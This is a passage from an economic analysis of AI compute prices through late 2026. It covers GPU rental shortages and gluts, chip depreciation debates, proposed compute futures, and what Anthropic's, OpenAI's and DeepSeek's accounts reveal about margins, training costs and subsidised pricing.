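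These are list prices. OpenRouter's data did not include discounts for cached tokens, which are parts of a prompt that a provider has already processed and can reuse at lower cost. An agent sends much of the same text again at every step, so these discounts can greatly reduce its bill. Gundlach and colleagues had to include them for software repair, but had no record of past cache prices, so they used current ones throughout. If discounts have grown, the price buyers pay has fallen faster than the averages indicate.

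The studies by Epoch AI, Gundlach and colleagues, and Demirer and colleagues that measure the price of a fixed capability all end in 2025. The record for late 2026 consists of average prices per token bought, such as the 39% fall in November that EconoTimes reported. A shift towards smaller models could explain that fall.

Chip rents rose in the same month, so hardware costs put upward pressure on the prices of providers that rent their chips. Rents would have to rise very sharply to cancel the software gains. If rents rose by 40% in a year while software improved 3.2-fold, the cost of a fixed capability would still fall by a factor of 2.3.

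## Why chip rents rose above cost in 2026

Chip rents rose despite better software. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the rent of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The H100 was three years old, and its owners had already paid for it. Electricity for the chip costs roughly ten cents an hour, so a higher power bill cannot explain the 65-cent increase.

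### Rent when the number of chips is fixed

Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, estimates that expanding chip production takes about 24 months and building a data centre takes 18 to 36 months. In the meantime, customers have to share the existing chips and those already on order.

An owner will rent out an idle chip for anything above its cash cost, which is the cost of electricity and operation. When some chips are idle, owners compete for customers and the rent falls towards cash cost. When every chip is busy, a higher rent can't add more chips that month, so customers compete for the existing ones and the rent rises until enough customers drop out. The chip's purchase price doesn't affect the rent in either case.

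Suppose 100,000 of the machines described at the start are for rent, each with a cash cost of $0.50 an hour and a full cost of $2.08. Four groups of customers would pay up to $8.00, $4.00, $1.50 and $0.60 an hour, and each group needs 40,000 machines. The two groups willing to pay the most take 80,000. The $1.50 group needs 40,000 but only 20,000 are left, so its members bid the rent up to $1.50.

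| | Machines | Each group needs | Last customers served | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 | 40,000 | Half of the $1.50 group | $1.50 |
| Shortage | 100,000 | 80,000 | A quarter of the $4.00 group | $4.00 |
| Glut | 200,000 | 40,000 | Everyone, with 40,000 machines idle | $0.50 |

Full cost is $2.08 in every row. The shortage starts before demand doubles. As soon as each group needs slightly more than 50,000 machines, the top two groups use every available machine and the rent jumps from $1.50 to $4.00. Real customers vary more smoothly than these groups, but the rent can still change much more than demand does.

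At $4.00 an hour, the rent includes $1.92 of scarcity rent above the full cost of $2.08, so investors order more machines. With demand doubled, 160,000 machines would serve everyone willing to pay more than $2.08, and the rent would settle at that price. But investors order without knowing what others have ordered, and the machines arrive a year or two later. If they order 120,000 instead of the 60,000 needed, the rent falls to $1.50 and they all lose money.

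Compute can't be stored, so there are no stockpiles to soften these swings. Oil traders can store oil during a glut and sell it in a shortage, but an hour of idle chip time is lost. Xing compares compute with electricity, whose spot price has at times exceeded 100 times its normal level. Chip rents are unlikely to rise that far, because many users can delay a job until the next day, while few people can wait that long to turn on the heating.

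### What the last customer will pay

A company that rents chips to sell tokens can pay at most what the tokens bring in. If a chip generates 3 million tokens an hour and they sell for $1.00 per million, that is $3.00 an hour. If the token price then halves while better software triples the output, the chip brings in $4.50 an hour. Chip rents can therefore rise while token prices fall, as long as output per chip grows by a larger factor than the token price falls.

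a16z's *Charts of the Week*, a newsletter from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reported that paid tokens fell from about 90 to about 50 cents per million in the first months of 2026 while the number processed roughly doubled. Customers' total spending therefore rose by only about 11%. If chips had produced no more tokens than before, each chip-hour would have earned 44% less, and these sellers could not have afforded higher rents. Some of the pressure on rents must have come from more productive software or from other users, such as developers training their own models.

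SemiAnalysis argues that rents can rise much further before they curb demand, because AI tools return five to ten times what they cost. SemiAnalysis sells data on this market and arranges some of the rentals, so it isn't neutral. More importantly, that return is for typical use, while the rent depends on the least valuable use that still gets a chip. A company might earn ten times its money when AI writes its software but barely break even when AI summarises its meetings. If rents rose, it would stop using AI for the summaries long before it stopped using it for software.

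### The 2023 shortage and the 2024 glut

The previous shortage ended quickly, as the entrepreneur Eugene Cheah described in *$2 H100s* (October 2024). The H100 rented for about $4.70 an hour when it reached the market in March 2023, and desperate start-ups were soon paying over $8. By the start of 2024 the rent was about $2.85. In August 2024, customers bidding for a few chips for days or weeks could get them for $1 to $2.

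The overshoot in the example above was part of the cause. Many chips ordered in 2023 arrived at least six months late, when newer chips were also reaching the market. Demand had shifted too, because many companies were adapting free open-weight models instead of training their own. Cheah estimated that fewer than 50 teams in the world still needed 16 or more linked H100 servers for training, and that more than 50 clusters of that size existed.

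Resale made the fall in rents steeper. In 2023 many start-ups signed contracts of three to five years at around $4 an hour, often paying half or more in advance. When they finished training or gave up on it, they rented out the unused time. They couldn't get their prepayments back, so almost any rent was better than none. This pushed the price down towards the flat part of the supply line, even though no data centre had chosen to sell at a loss.

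To calculate what a new owner needed, Cheah put the cost of an installed H100 at $50,000 or more and assumed a five-year life, no idle time and a rent that gradually halved over that period.

| Starting rent per hour | Result for the buyer |
|---|---|
| Above $2.85 | Better than investing in the stock market |
| $1.65 to $2.85 | A profit, but less than the stock market |
| Below $1.65 | A loss |

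With rents near $2, he advised readers to rent H100s rather than buy them. He thought his assumption about falling rents might be generous, since they had been dropping by at least 40% a year. If rents had kept falling by 40% a year from $2.85 at the start of 2024, an H100 would have rented for about $0.65 in late November 2026. It actually rented for between $2 and $5, depending on the measure.

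Suppose someone had ignored the advice, bought an H100 for $50,000, and earned an average of $2.00 an hour for two years, with running costs of $0.50 an hour and no idle time. To make 10% a year over a five-year life, that buyer would need to earn about $2.00 an hour for the remaining three years. In October 2026 H100s were renting for $2.74 an hour. The buyer would probably have made that return despite the break-even calculation, but only because of a second shortage that few people expected.

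### The rise in 2026

SemiAnalysis reports that demand for the H100 held firm in late 2025. Most observers that year had expected H100 rents to fall further because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do the same work for less. Customers took most of the remaining spare capacity in January and February 2026, mainly for generating images and video and for running agents. By March, half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for 64 older chips had none, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some customers were paying $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's spot market, where the cloud company sells leftover capacity.

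The price of the B200 on Ornn's index rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later, according to the investor Tunguz. Its premium over the older H200 widened from $0.28 to $1.80. Tunguz noticed that jumps in the B200's price tended to coincide with or follow releases of major AI models. It is plausible that the releases caused the jumps, but developers release models so often that almost any jump would fall near one.

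Rents rose for older chips too. Using figures from the price-data company Silicon Data, a16z found that rents for the H100 and the six-year-old A100 had risen since the start of the year.

Cloud companies then raised their list prices too. In May, Nebius, which specialises in renting out AI chips, charged $2.95 an hour for an H100 and $6.10 for a B300. From 1 October it raised these prices to $4.50 and $9.50, more than 50% above their May levels (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). Its managers said they could already sell all their 2027 capacity on the terms of their latest contracts.

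Renewals show the same change. In March SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. Nvidia said on its November earnings call that multi-year renewals for its Hopper chips, the H100 and H200, were going for twice the original price and that B300 rents had risen by more than 60% since launch, according to DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), an AI-compiled brief. The doubling cannot apply to contracts from the 2023 peak, because twice $4 would be $8, more than either chip rented for by any measure that month. The original contracts must therefore mostly date from the glut.

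How far rents were above cost depends on whose cost estimate one uses. SemiAnalysis has put the full hourly cost of an H100 at $1.17 and of a B300 at $2.26. By these estimates, in October the average H100 rented for 2.3 times its cost, and Nebius's new B300 price was 4.2 times the chip's cost. H100 owners would still have made a profit at the low of $1.70, a price Cheah would have called barely enough to avoid a loss.

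The B300's rent may have fallen in late November because customers expected more B300s to arrive soon, as EconoTimes suggested. But the H200's rent rose by 14.7% in the same week, so weekly changes are weak evidence about whether the shortage is ending.

### Why most chips still rent for close to cost

The prices in the news come from a small part of the market. SemiAnalysis divides rentals into those of less than three months, those of three months to about three years, and those of four or five years. AI developers dominate the longest contracts and may rent 24,000 chips or more in a single deal. These deals usually give the chips' owner an annual return in the teens.

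A return in the teens puts the rent close to full cost. For the machine in the example, raising the return from 10% to 15% raises the rent from $2.08 to $2.25. Even in a shortage, a forecaster can therefore estimate what a large developer will pay over five years by starting from the cost of the hardware.

Long contracts also make the rest of the market more volatile. If developers hold 80,000 of 100,000 chips on long contracts, everyone else shares 20,000. If the developers then take another 5,000, total supply is unchanged but everyone else loses a quarter of theirs. SemiAnalysis describes this happening in early 2026, when developers renewed contracts on their old H100 clusters instead of releasing them and rented extra chips on shorter terms.

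### Several prices for the same chip

In autumn 2026 an H100 had at least four prices.

| What it measures | Date | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Completed rentals at specialised AI cloud companies | 16 October | $2.74 |
| "Implied" price | 28 November | $2.95 |
| Median of 36 advertised rates | 12–18 October | $3.53 |
| Nebius's list price without a contract | from 1 October | $4.50 |

The index of completed rentals gives more weight to large deals and adjusts outliers, according to EconoTimes. Large customers get better rates, so this weighting tends to lower the index. The median of advertised rates counts a small provider's listing as much as a large one's, whether or not anyone rents at that price. Neither measure includes the private long-term contracts under which most chips are rented.

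Analysts calculate an implied price from other prices instead of observing it in a rental. EconoTimes does not explain how it got its figures, and some look odd. It put the H200 at $6.88, more than twice the H100, although the two chips have the same computing power and differ mainly in memory. The H200's extra memory is valuable for running large models, but a gap that wide may also mean that few H200s were being rented.

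Advertised prices also lag demand. According to SemiAnalysis, providers set a fixed hourly price for short rentals and leave it unchanged for long periods. When demand rises, their chips are fully rented before they raise the price. In early 2026, a forecaster watching list prices would have seen a calm market while customers could not find a chip. To avoid this lag, SemiAnalysis asks more than 100 buyers and sellers each month what they agreed on for a one-year contract. It also publishes a separate hourly index that, according to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, combines posted prices from many sources with such surveys.

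Even "one H100 for one hour" is not a uniform product. Cheah found that in 2024, clusters with the fast connections needed for training rented for more than those without. Comparing different chips is harder still. In *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) converted several chips into H100 equivalents, once from measured performance and once from the manufacturers' specifications. The two results differed by 10.5% for the H200 and by 74.2% for AMD's MI300X. Li and colleagues are promoting their own unit of measurement, but a gap of that size would be a problem for any index that mixes chips.

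### Costs that rose with rents

Memory was also in short supply. SemiAnalysis estimates that in the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common kinds of memory chip were far above their level a year earlier: about four times as high for LPDDR5 and about five times as high for DDR5. Server makers, worried about their margins, raised the price of AI servers by far more than the extra cost of the memory.

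Suppose $2,000 of the example machine's $40,000 price was memory, memory became five times as expensive, and the maker passed on only the increase. The machine would now cost $48,000, and its full cost would rise from $2.08 to $2.39 an hour. A floor calculated a year earlier would be 13% too low, for the same reason that oil break-even prices rose and fell with the price of oil.

Demand for AI pushed up both server prices and chip rents. The higher rents were not just suppliers passing on their costs, because owners of existing chips raised their rents too, though they bore none of the increase. Higher server prices did contribute by reducing expected profits, which led some operators to postpone or cancel new data centres and kept the chips they would have installed off the market. In the long run, more expensive memory also raises the level to which rents fall once supply catches up, unless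 memory makers expand too and their prices drop again.

SemiAnalysis also describes a feedback loop. When rents rise, cloud companies hurry to order hardware before it becomes more expensive, which worsens the shortage for a while and raises prices again. Many companies therefore order at once, as they did in 2023.

### How many years a chip stays useful

Any estimate of a chip's full cost depends on how long the chip is assumed to last, which investors have argued about since 2025. According to coai's *Burry Was Right About the Chips*, Google and Microsoft have gone from depreciating their servers over three years to six, and Meta from three to five and a half. The investor Michael Burry estimates that these longer lifetimes will understate the industry's costs by $176 billion through 2028. Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation* cites a calculation in the Economist that lifetimes of only one or two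 years could reduce the value of large technology companies by $2 trillion to $4 trillion.

Bitcoin mining is a weaker comparison for AI chips than sceptics suggest. DSHR's Blog (2025) cites an estimate that mining machines were worth running for only 16 months before more efficient ones displaced them, although their owners' accounts assumed five years. But the Bitcoin network pays out a fixed number of new coins however many machines compete for them, so each new machine takes income from the old ones, whereas AI customers can buy more computing when more is available. Electricity is also most of the cost of running a mining machine for a year, while for an AI chip it is small compared with what the chip earns.

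On the other side, MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* quotes an AI cloud executive who said that his company still uses fully depreciated chips and that the critics had been wrong all along. He has an obvious interest in long lifetimes, but rents so far support his view. As a simple yardstick, six-year straight-line depreciation would lower the H100's first rent, $4.70 in March 2023, by one-sixth of that amount each year. The actual rents below come from Cheah, SemiAnalysis and EconoTimes, and they mix several kinds of price.

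| Date | Six-year yardstick | Actual rent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $4.05 | $2.85 | 30% below |
| August 2024 | $3.59 | $1.00 to $2.00 | 44% to 72% below |
| October 2025 | $2.68 | $1.70 | 36% below |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | $2.35 | none |
| October 2026 | $1.89 | $2.74 | 45% above |
| November 2026 | $1.83 | $2.95 | 61% above |

The six-year depreciation schedule for the H100 looked far too optimistic during the glut of 2024 and 2025, and too cautious during the shortage of 2026, though the chip itself had not changed. Critics were wrong to treat the low rents of the glut as proof that the chip had a short useful life, and the high rents of the shortage don't prove that it has a long one.

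How soon an owner scraps a chip depends on the rent of the chips that replace it. If a new chip that does ten times the work rents for $10 an hour, the old one is worth $1.00 an hour, twice the example's cash cost of $0.50, and its owner keeps it. If the new chip rents for $4.00, the old one is worth $0.40 and its owner switches it off. Nvidia advertises that its next generation, Vera Rubin, has a tenth of Blackwell's cost per token, so owners could retire many older chips quickly once the shortage ends.

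### Futures contracts on compute

Oil price forecasters can look at futures, which are contracts that fix a price today for a later date. In August 2026, the exchange operator CME Group (2026) and Silicon Data announced futures for compute, one based on the rent of an H100 chip and the other on that of a B200. Each contract covers 730 chip-hours, about one month of continuous use, and buyers could trade contracts for each of the next 36 months (CME Group, *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts*, 2026).

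The contracts settle in cash against Silicon Data's index, with no delivery of chips. Suppose a start-up expects to rent 100 H100s for a month in 2028 and buys 100 contracts for that month at $2.50 an hour. If the index is $3.50 that month, the start-up receives $1.00 × 730 hours × 100 chips = $73,000, which offsets its higher rent. If the index is $1.80, it pays $51,100 but rents its chips more cheaply. Either way, it effectively pays $2.50 an hour per chip.

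That works only if the start-up's own rent follows the index. According to Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*, it may not, because rents vary with the chip, the location and the terms of the contract. In October, Nebius's list price was $1.76 an hour higher than the average price of completed rentals.

As of early December 2026, CME's contracts have not started trading. CME planned to launch them on 5 October, but Campbell's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported that the US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), did not approve them in time. In November, 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the CFTC would extend its review by at least 60 more days, so trading cannot begin before early 2027. The regulator worries that rents are not transparent enough and that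 the few companies that dominate the supply could manipulate them. It has also asked for comments on contracts with no end date and on contracts that deliver actual compute, according to Willkie's *Great Question, Let's Break It Down* (2026).

*CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, objected to the long review because the prediction market Kalshi already offers a similar product. A rival plan is also waiting. Li and colleagues note that in September Nodal Exchange and the data company Compute Desk announced cash-settled futures on a different rent index, which covers both Hopper and Blackwell chips.

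### What a forward price would add

A cost estimate is the same in a glut as in a shortage. A forward price, which is today's price for compute at a later date, also reflects what traders expect of demand, chip deliveries and new data centres. Ordinary rental contracts already contain some of this information. If a one-year contract costs $3.00 an hour and a two-year contract $2.50, the second year costs $2.00 an hour, ignoring interest, which implies an expected fall in rent of a third. A full cost of $2.08 would suggest a similar rent, but not when rents will reach it.

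Forward prices might be better forecasts for compute than for oil. When oil for later delivery costs much more than oil today, traders buy oil, store it and resell it, which links the two prices. Compute can't be stored, so its forward price can depend entirely on what traders expect for the delivery month. However, it can also include a charge for insurance. Drawing on research on electricity futures, Xing expects that when demand is volatile and sudden price rises are more likely than sudden falls, buyers will pay more than the price they expect. A forward price of $3.00 might then mean that traders expect $2.70 and are paying $0.30 for certainty.

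Traders' expectations can also change fast. SemiAnalysis noted that in spring 2026, shares in companies that rent out chips were near their lowest in months even as rents climbed, because investors still expected a glut. By late September, Nebius was worth more than 20 times its expected 2026 revenue, and Scott concluded that investors were counting on high rents well into 2027. Forward prices set in March would probably have been too low, and those set in September might turn out too high.

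CME's contracts would extend three years ahead, about as long as a new data centre takes to build. Most of the chips that will run in the first half of that period are already on order, so the rent will depend mainly on demand, which costs don't predict. Beyond three years, investors have time to respond, and the full cost of new chips becomes a better guide if the forecaster can guess what it will be.

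## Profit margins and training costs in the price of AI

The rent a token seller pays for a chip is income to the chip's owner, and the price the owner paid for the chip is income to Nvidia. A cost floor for tokens therefore includes the profits of every supplier in the chain, and those profits can shrink without any change in technology.

### Where a dollar spent on tokens goes

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published detailed accounts in October 2026 in its prospectus for selling shares to the public. A November amendment added third-quarter results, which showed that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic 58% of its revenue, according to 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*. That left 42% for staff, other expenses and any profit.

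Anthropic rents nearly all of its compute. The machine from the earlier examples, which costs $40,000 and rents for its full cost of $2.08 an hour, gives a rough idea of where the 58 cents go next. This assumes that Nvidia receives the whole $40,000 and earns its latest gross margin of 74.8% on it.

| Who receives the money | What it pays for | Cents per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Staff, other expenses and any profit | 42 |
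| Cloud company | Electricity and operation | 14 |
| Cloud company | Return on the money invested | 9 |
| Chip maker | Gross profit | 26 |
| Chip maker's suppliers | Direct cost of the chips | 9 |

Only 23 cents go to running the machines and making the chips. The actual split is different, because Anthropic also uses chips designed by Google and Amazon, server builders take a share, and Nvidia pays for research out of its gross profit. The 9 cents of direct cost also include other companies' profits, such as those of the memory makers whose prices rose steeply in 2026.

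If competition cut Nvidia's gross margin to 50%, the same machine would sell for about $20,200. Its full cost would fall 38%, from $2.08 to $1.30 an hour, with no improvement in the chip.

The cloud company's margin depends on the customer. Under a long contract with a 15% return, rent for the example machine is only 8% above full cost. By contrast, SemiAnalysis's cost estimate implies that 57% of October's average H100 rent was profit.

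Tunguz (2026), in *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?*, used company filings to estimate how companies across the whole chain share gross profit. Assuming that companies selling AI applications have a 40% margin, he estimates that they receive 40% of the total, specialised AI clouds 28% and companies that serve models 24%. These shares are before depreciation, so the money a cloud needs to pay for its chips counts as profit. On the example machine, gross profit before depreciation is $1.58 of the $2.08 rent, but $1.25 of that is needed to replace the machine.

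Companies also try to capture their suppliers' margins. Google runs its models on its own chips and so avoids Nvidia's markup. Anthropic has begun buying its own chips for some data centres that other companies operate, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). These moves lower the company's own costs, but they lower the market price only if the highest-cost supplier needed to meet demand no longer pays the markup.

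### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic measures what it calls compute efficiency, its revenue divided by its spending on compute and infrastructure. The profile *Anthropic*, by the investment research firm Sacra, gives the figures for the third quarter and the first nine months, from which the earlier figures can be calculated.

| 2026 | Revenue, billions | Compute and infrastructure, billions | Revenue per dollar of compute |
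|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.73 | about $3.4 | about $1.40 |
| Second quarter | $11.56 | about $5.6 | $2.08 |
| First half | $16.29 | $8.95 | $1.82 |
| Third quarter | $16.96 | $9.86 | $1.72 |

The ratio was only about 0.40 in early 2025, according to Lorica's *Anthropic’s IPO* (2026). He points out that the spending covers training new models as well as serving customers. The ratio therefore can't be used to calculate the cost of a token, and Sacra warns that it isn't a gross margin.

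Compute's share of revenue does set a lower limit on the margin, though. In the second quarter, Anthropic's compute cost 48% of its revenue. If all of that compute had served customers, the margin over serving compute would have been 52%. Some of it went to training, so the true margin must have been higher. The same reasoning gives a margin of at least 42% for the third quarter.

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. The amended prospectus attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute on short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than multi-year capacity, and to a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic did not say how much more the short-term compute cost. With the same revenue,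 the ratio would have stayed at 2.08 if that compute had cost about $3.3 billion, so a premium of roughly 50% would explain its entire fall. The scarcity rent in the chip market thus passed directly into a developer's costs.

Anthropic did not pass on its higher costs in the price of tokens. Price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Together, the lower prices and higher costs reduced its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out share-based pay and the donations, from 19% to 15%.

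Competition is a likely reason. In May, Anthropic's models did 57% of the coding work of hundreds of engineers at the software company Rippling, and OpenAI's did 16%. The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity* reports that OpenAI has since taken the lead there and attributes the change to OpenAI's lower prices. One customer is weak evidence about a whole market, but a forecaster who knew only that Anthropic's compute had become more expensive would have wrongly predicted that Anthropic's prices would rise.

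Long contracts may make future prices even less dependent on cost. Anthropic has signed about $895 billion of commitments, almost all for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. Tully reports that 70% of the value of a $630 billion group of deals is non-cancellable.

A developer that can't cancel its compute rental owes the rent whether or not it serves anyone, so it spends almost no extra cash on each token, unlike a provider that rents by the hour. If demand fell short, Anthropic would gain from selling spare capacity at almost any price, as the start-ups with prepaid H100s did in 2024.

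### The 85% margin

Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, published in the same week as the prospectus, has a much higher figure in its headline. An 85% margin leaves costs of 15 cents per dollar of revenue, which would have been $1.7 billion in the second quarter, when Anthropic's compute bill was $5.6 billion. The figure must therefore leave out about two-thirds of Anthropic's compute or cover only part of its business.

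The most natural reading of the 85% figure is a gross margin on serving customers, which leaves out training and research. But the headline doesn't define the term, and a margin on one product or one group of customers would fit the totals equally well. The definition affects any estimate of cost based on price. Anthropic lists Opus 5.5 at $20 per million output tokens. An 85% margin implies a cost of $3.00, while dividing the cost of all Anthropic's third-quarter compute among its customers in proportion to what they paid implies $11.60.

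Earlier projections that Anthropic showed to investors put its gross margin at roughly 50%, rising towards 77% by 2028, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). They are already out of date, because they had revenue reaching $70 billion in 2028, and Sacra estimates that Anthropic was earning at an annual rate of $80 billion by the end of October 2026. A 50% gross margin would also have meant costs of $5.8 billion in the second quarter, more than the entire compute bill. The second-quarter accounts are then consistent with a margin on serving compute of anywhere from a little over 52% to 85%.

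### OpenAI's losses and DeepSeek's theoretical profit

OpenAI's accounts for 2025 look very different. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarises the figures, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, an operating loss of $20.92 billion. (Its net loss was $60.4 billion, but most of the difference seems to come from revaluing financial instruments, which has nothing to do with the cost of AI.)

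To cover all its costs on the same sales, OpenAI would have needed to charge 2.6 times as much. Instead it cut its prices in 2026. Its accounts don't show that it sold tokens below the cost of serving them, since its $34 billion in costs includes research, training and staff.

About half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, one of OpenAI's large shareholders. Google and Amazon also invest in Anthropic and sell it compute. A supplier that owns part of its customer may accept a lower price for compute in return for a more valuable stake, or may invest money that comes back to it as sales. The compute costs in a developer's accounts may therefore differ from the prices an unrelated customer would pay.

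DeepSeek made the most direct statement about serving costs. In early 2025 it published its running cost of $87,072 a day and calculated that its revenue would have been $562,027 a day if it had sold every token at the list price of its R1 model. It called this a cost profit margin of 545%. As a share of revenue, which is how companies usually report margins, the profit would be 85%.

DeepSeek called the revenue theoretical and said that its actual revenue was much lower, because its V3 model was priced below R1, it gave discounts at night, and people used its website and app for free. Still, it needed to collect only 16% of the theoretical amount to cover the cost of its chips. If DeepSeek's figures are right, this strengthens Du's argument that R1's low price reflected low cost and not a willingness to lose money, though the figures leave out the costs of training, research and staff.

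### Why training costs don't set a minimum price

The price DeepSeek charged for R1 was unrelated to what the model cost to train, because training is a sunk cost.

A forecaster who wants to include training in the cost of a token has to divide the training cost by the number of tokens the model will ever produce. Suppose training cost $400 million, the top of Du's range, and serving costs $1.00 per million tokens.

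| | 100 trillion tokens sold | 4,000 trillion tokens sold |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost per million tokens | $4.00 | $0.10 |
| Serving cost per million tokens | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Calculated full cost | $5.00 | $1.10 |
| Result over the model's life at a price of $1.50 | $350 million loss | $1.6 billion profit |

The calculated price floor differs by a factor of 4.5 between the two columns, although the model is the same. Nobody knows the volume on the day of release, and it depends partly on the price, which the calculation is meant to predict.

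Suppose the developer expected the larger volume but got the smaller one, and a rival sells an equally good model at $1.50. If the developer charges its full cost of $5.00, it sells almost nothing and loses the whole $400 million. If it charges $1.50, it recovers $50 million, so it will sell below full cost.

The volume is especially hard to guess because models become outdated quickly. Lorica reports that models released in the previous six months brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks at six to twelve months. A developer therefore has perhaps a year to recover most of what it spent, and a rival's release can shorten that time.

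### How training costs affect later models

Training costs matter before the developer spends them. Suppose a model would cost $2 billion to train and the developer would probably sell 1,000 trillion tokens from it. To recover the training cost, the developer needs to earn $2.00 per million tokens above the cost of serving. If it expects rivals to push that markup down to $0.50, it would recover only $500 million, so it is better off not training the model.

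The decision affects which capabilities arrive later and how many sellers offer them, but not the price of existing models. Developers keep selling those models as long as the price is above the cost of serving them.

Training costs can affect the markup by limiting the number of sellers. If customers are willing to pay $6 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $2 billion a year, the market has room for at most three developers. If that yearly cost rises to $3 billion, the market has room for at most two, who can probably charge more because they have fewer rivals. Higher training costs can therefore raise the price of new capabilities, but the size of the increase depends on how fiercely the remaining developers compete, not on any cost per token.

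A developer that wants to stay at the frontier also has to keep training new models. Lorica argues that Anthropic can't easily cut its research spending, because customers move quickly to newer models and competitors would gain an opening. A developer without other income therefore needs enough revenue over several years to cover training as well as serving. Not every price has to cover training, so the developer can recover those costs from its newest model and sell last year's for little more than the cost of electricity and chips.

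Some developers train models without expecting to earn the cost back from selling tokens. In October 2026 Meta released the parameters of Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters, and it makes no money directly from the model, according to Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*. This is still compatible with the weaker claim that somebody has to expect some benefit from training a model, which for Meta might be better products or weaker rivals. Other companies can serve an open-weight model without having paid for its training, so their prices don't have to cover that cost. For example, Sacra notes that American companies such as Fireworks now sell access to Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026.

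Other developers rely on investors. OpenAI could spend 2.6 times its revenue in 2025 because investors expected profits later. Anthropic has needed less of this support than its losses suggest. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, and that its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026.

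Developers still need to recover training costs, but investor funding lets them wait years to do so, and they may never recover the costs if the investors turn out to be wrong. That funding can also become scarcer. 吕 cites market reports that OpenAI reduced its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion. A forecaster who uses training costs to predict which models will exist in 2028 therefore also needs to predict what investors will believe in 2027 about recovering those costs.

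### Prices below the cost of serving

A price that ignores training can still cover the cost of serving. Some prices may not cover even that, and commentators often conclude that AI is cheap only because of subsidies and will become expensive when they end. But "subsidy" can describe several situations, and the seller could avoid a loss by refusing the customer only when the price is below cash cost.

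Flat subscriptions are the most common example. SemiAnalysis tested the usage limits of the main plans. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Subscription Value Gap*, reports that a $200 monthly plan from Anthropic buys about five times as much usage as one from OpenAI, valued at the companies' prices per token. He describes both companies as trimming subsidies before going public.

But the price per token includes a markup, so a large discount from it need not be a loss. If serving costs 15% of the list price, a $200 plan loses money only on subscribers who use more than about $1,330 worth of tokens a month at list price. At 58%, the threshold is about $345. Many subscribers use far less than their plan allows, and their payments can cover the losses on the heaviest users. Profit therefore depends on average use, whereas the SemiAnalysis test measured the most a subscriber can use.

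Flat plans also make sense for a profit-maximising company. The Toulouse School of Economics article *How should AI be priced?* (2026) summarises a model by Alex Smolin and two co-authors in which sellers can't see what each customer uses tokens for. Sellers offer a choice of token budgets, and customers reveal their demand by choosing one. Heavy users pay more in total but often less per token. Within a budget, an extra token costs the user nothing, which is less than it costs to produce, but the plan as a whole can still be profitable.

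According to the same article, the simple price per token that developers pay is a sign that sellers are putting growth ahead of short-term profit. This suggests that they charge a smaller markup than they could, which is not the same as selling at a loss.

Free tiers come closer to a real subsidy, because free users take up chip time without paying. Part of the cost is a marketing expense, since some free users later subscribe. Advertising can cover another part, and Sacra reports that OpenAI has begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT's free tier and its cheap Go plan. Introductory offers work similarly but are temporary. A provider that charges $0.80 for usage that costs $1.00 to serve can still come out ahead if enough customers stay after the price rises to $1.50. Each month a customer stays at the higher price makes up for two and a half months at the lower one. The strategy fails if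 customers leave for another introductory offer, which is easy when switching models takes little work.

Analysts disagree about how common real losses are. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) claims that the lowest prices on the market are below the cost of serving and that private lenders fund the gap. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* calls AI use "still partially subsidized" and expects prices to change as Anthropic answers to public shareholders. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026), however, considers it clear that serving models has a positive gross margin.

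Anthropic's accounts support Evans for the company as a whole. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 1.77 times its entire spending on compute, including training, so its customers on average paid well above the cost of the compute that served them. But subscriptions made up only 21% of that revenue, so Anthropic could be losing money on heavy subscribers and more than making it up from business customers who pay per token. PitchBook's claim is about the cheapest sellers, which Anthropic's accounts don't cover.

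If some AI prices are below cost, companies can raise them without changing the advertised price by limiting use. Forrester notes that Anthropic recently added usage limits that frustrated many customers. Halving the allowance of a $200 plan would double the price per token for anyone who uses all of it.

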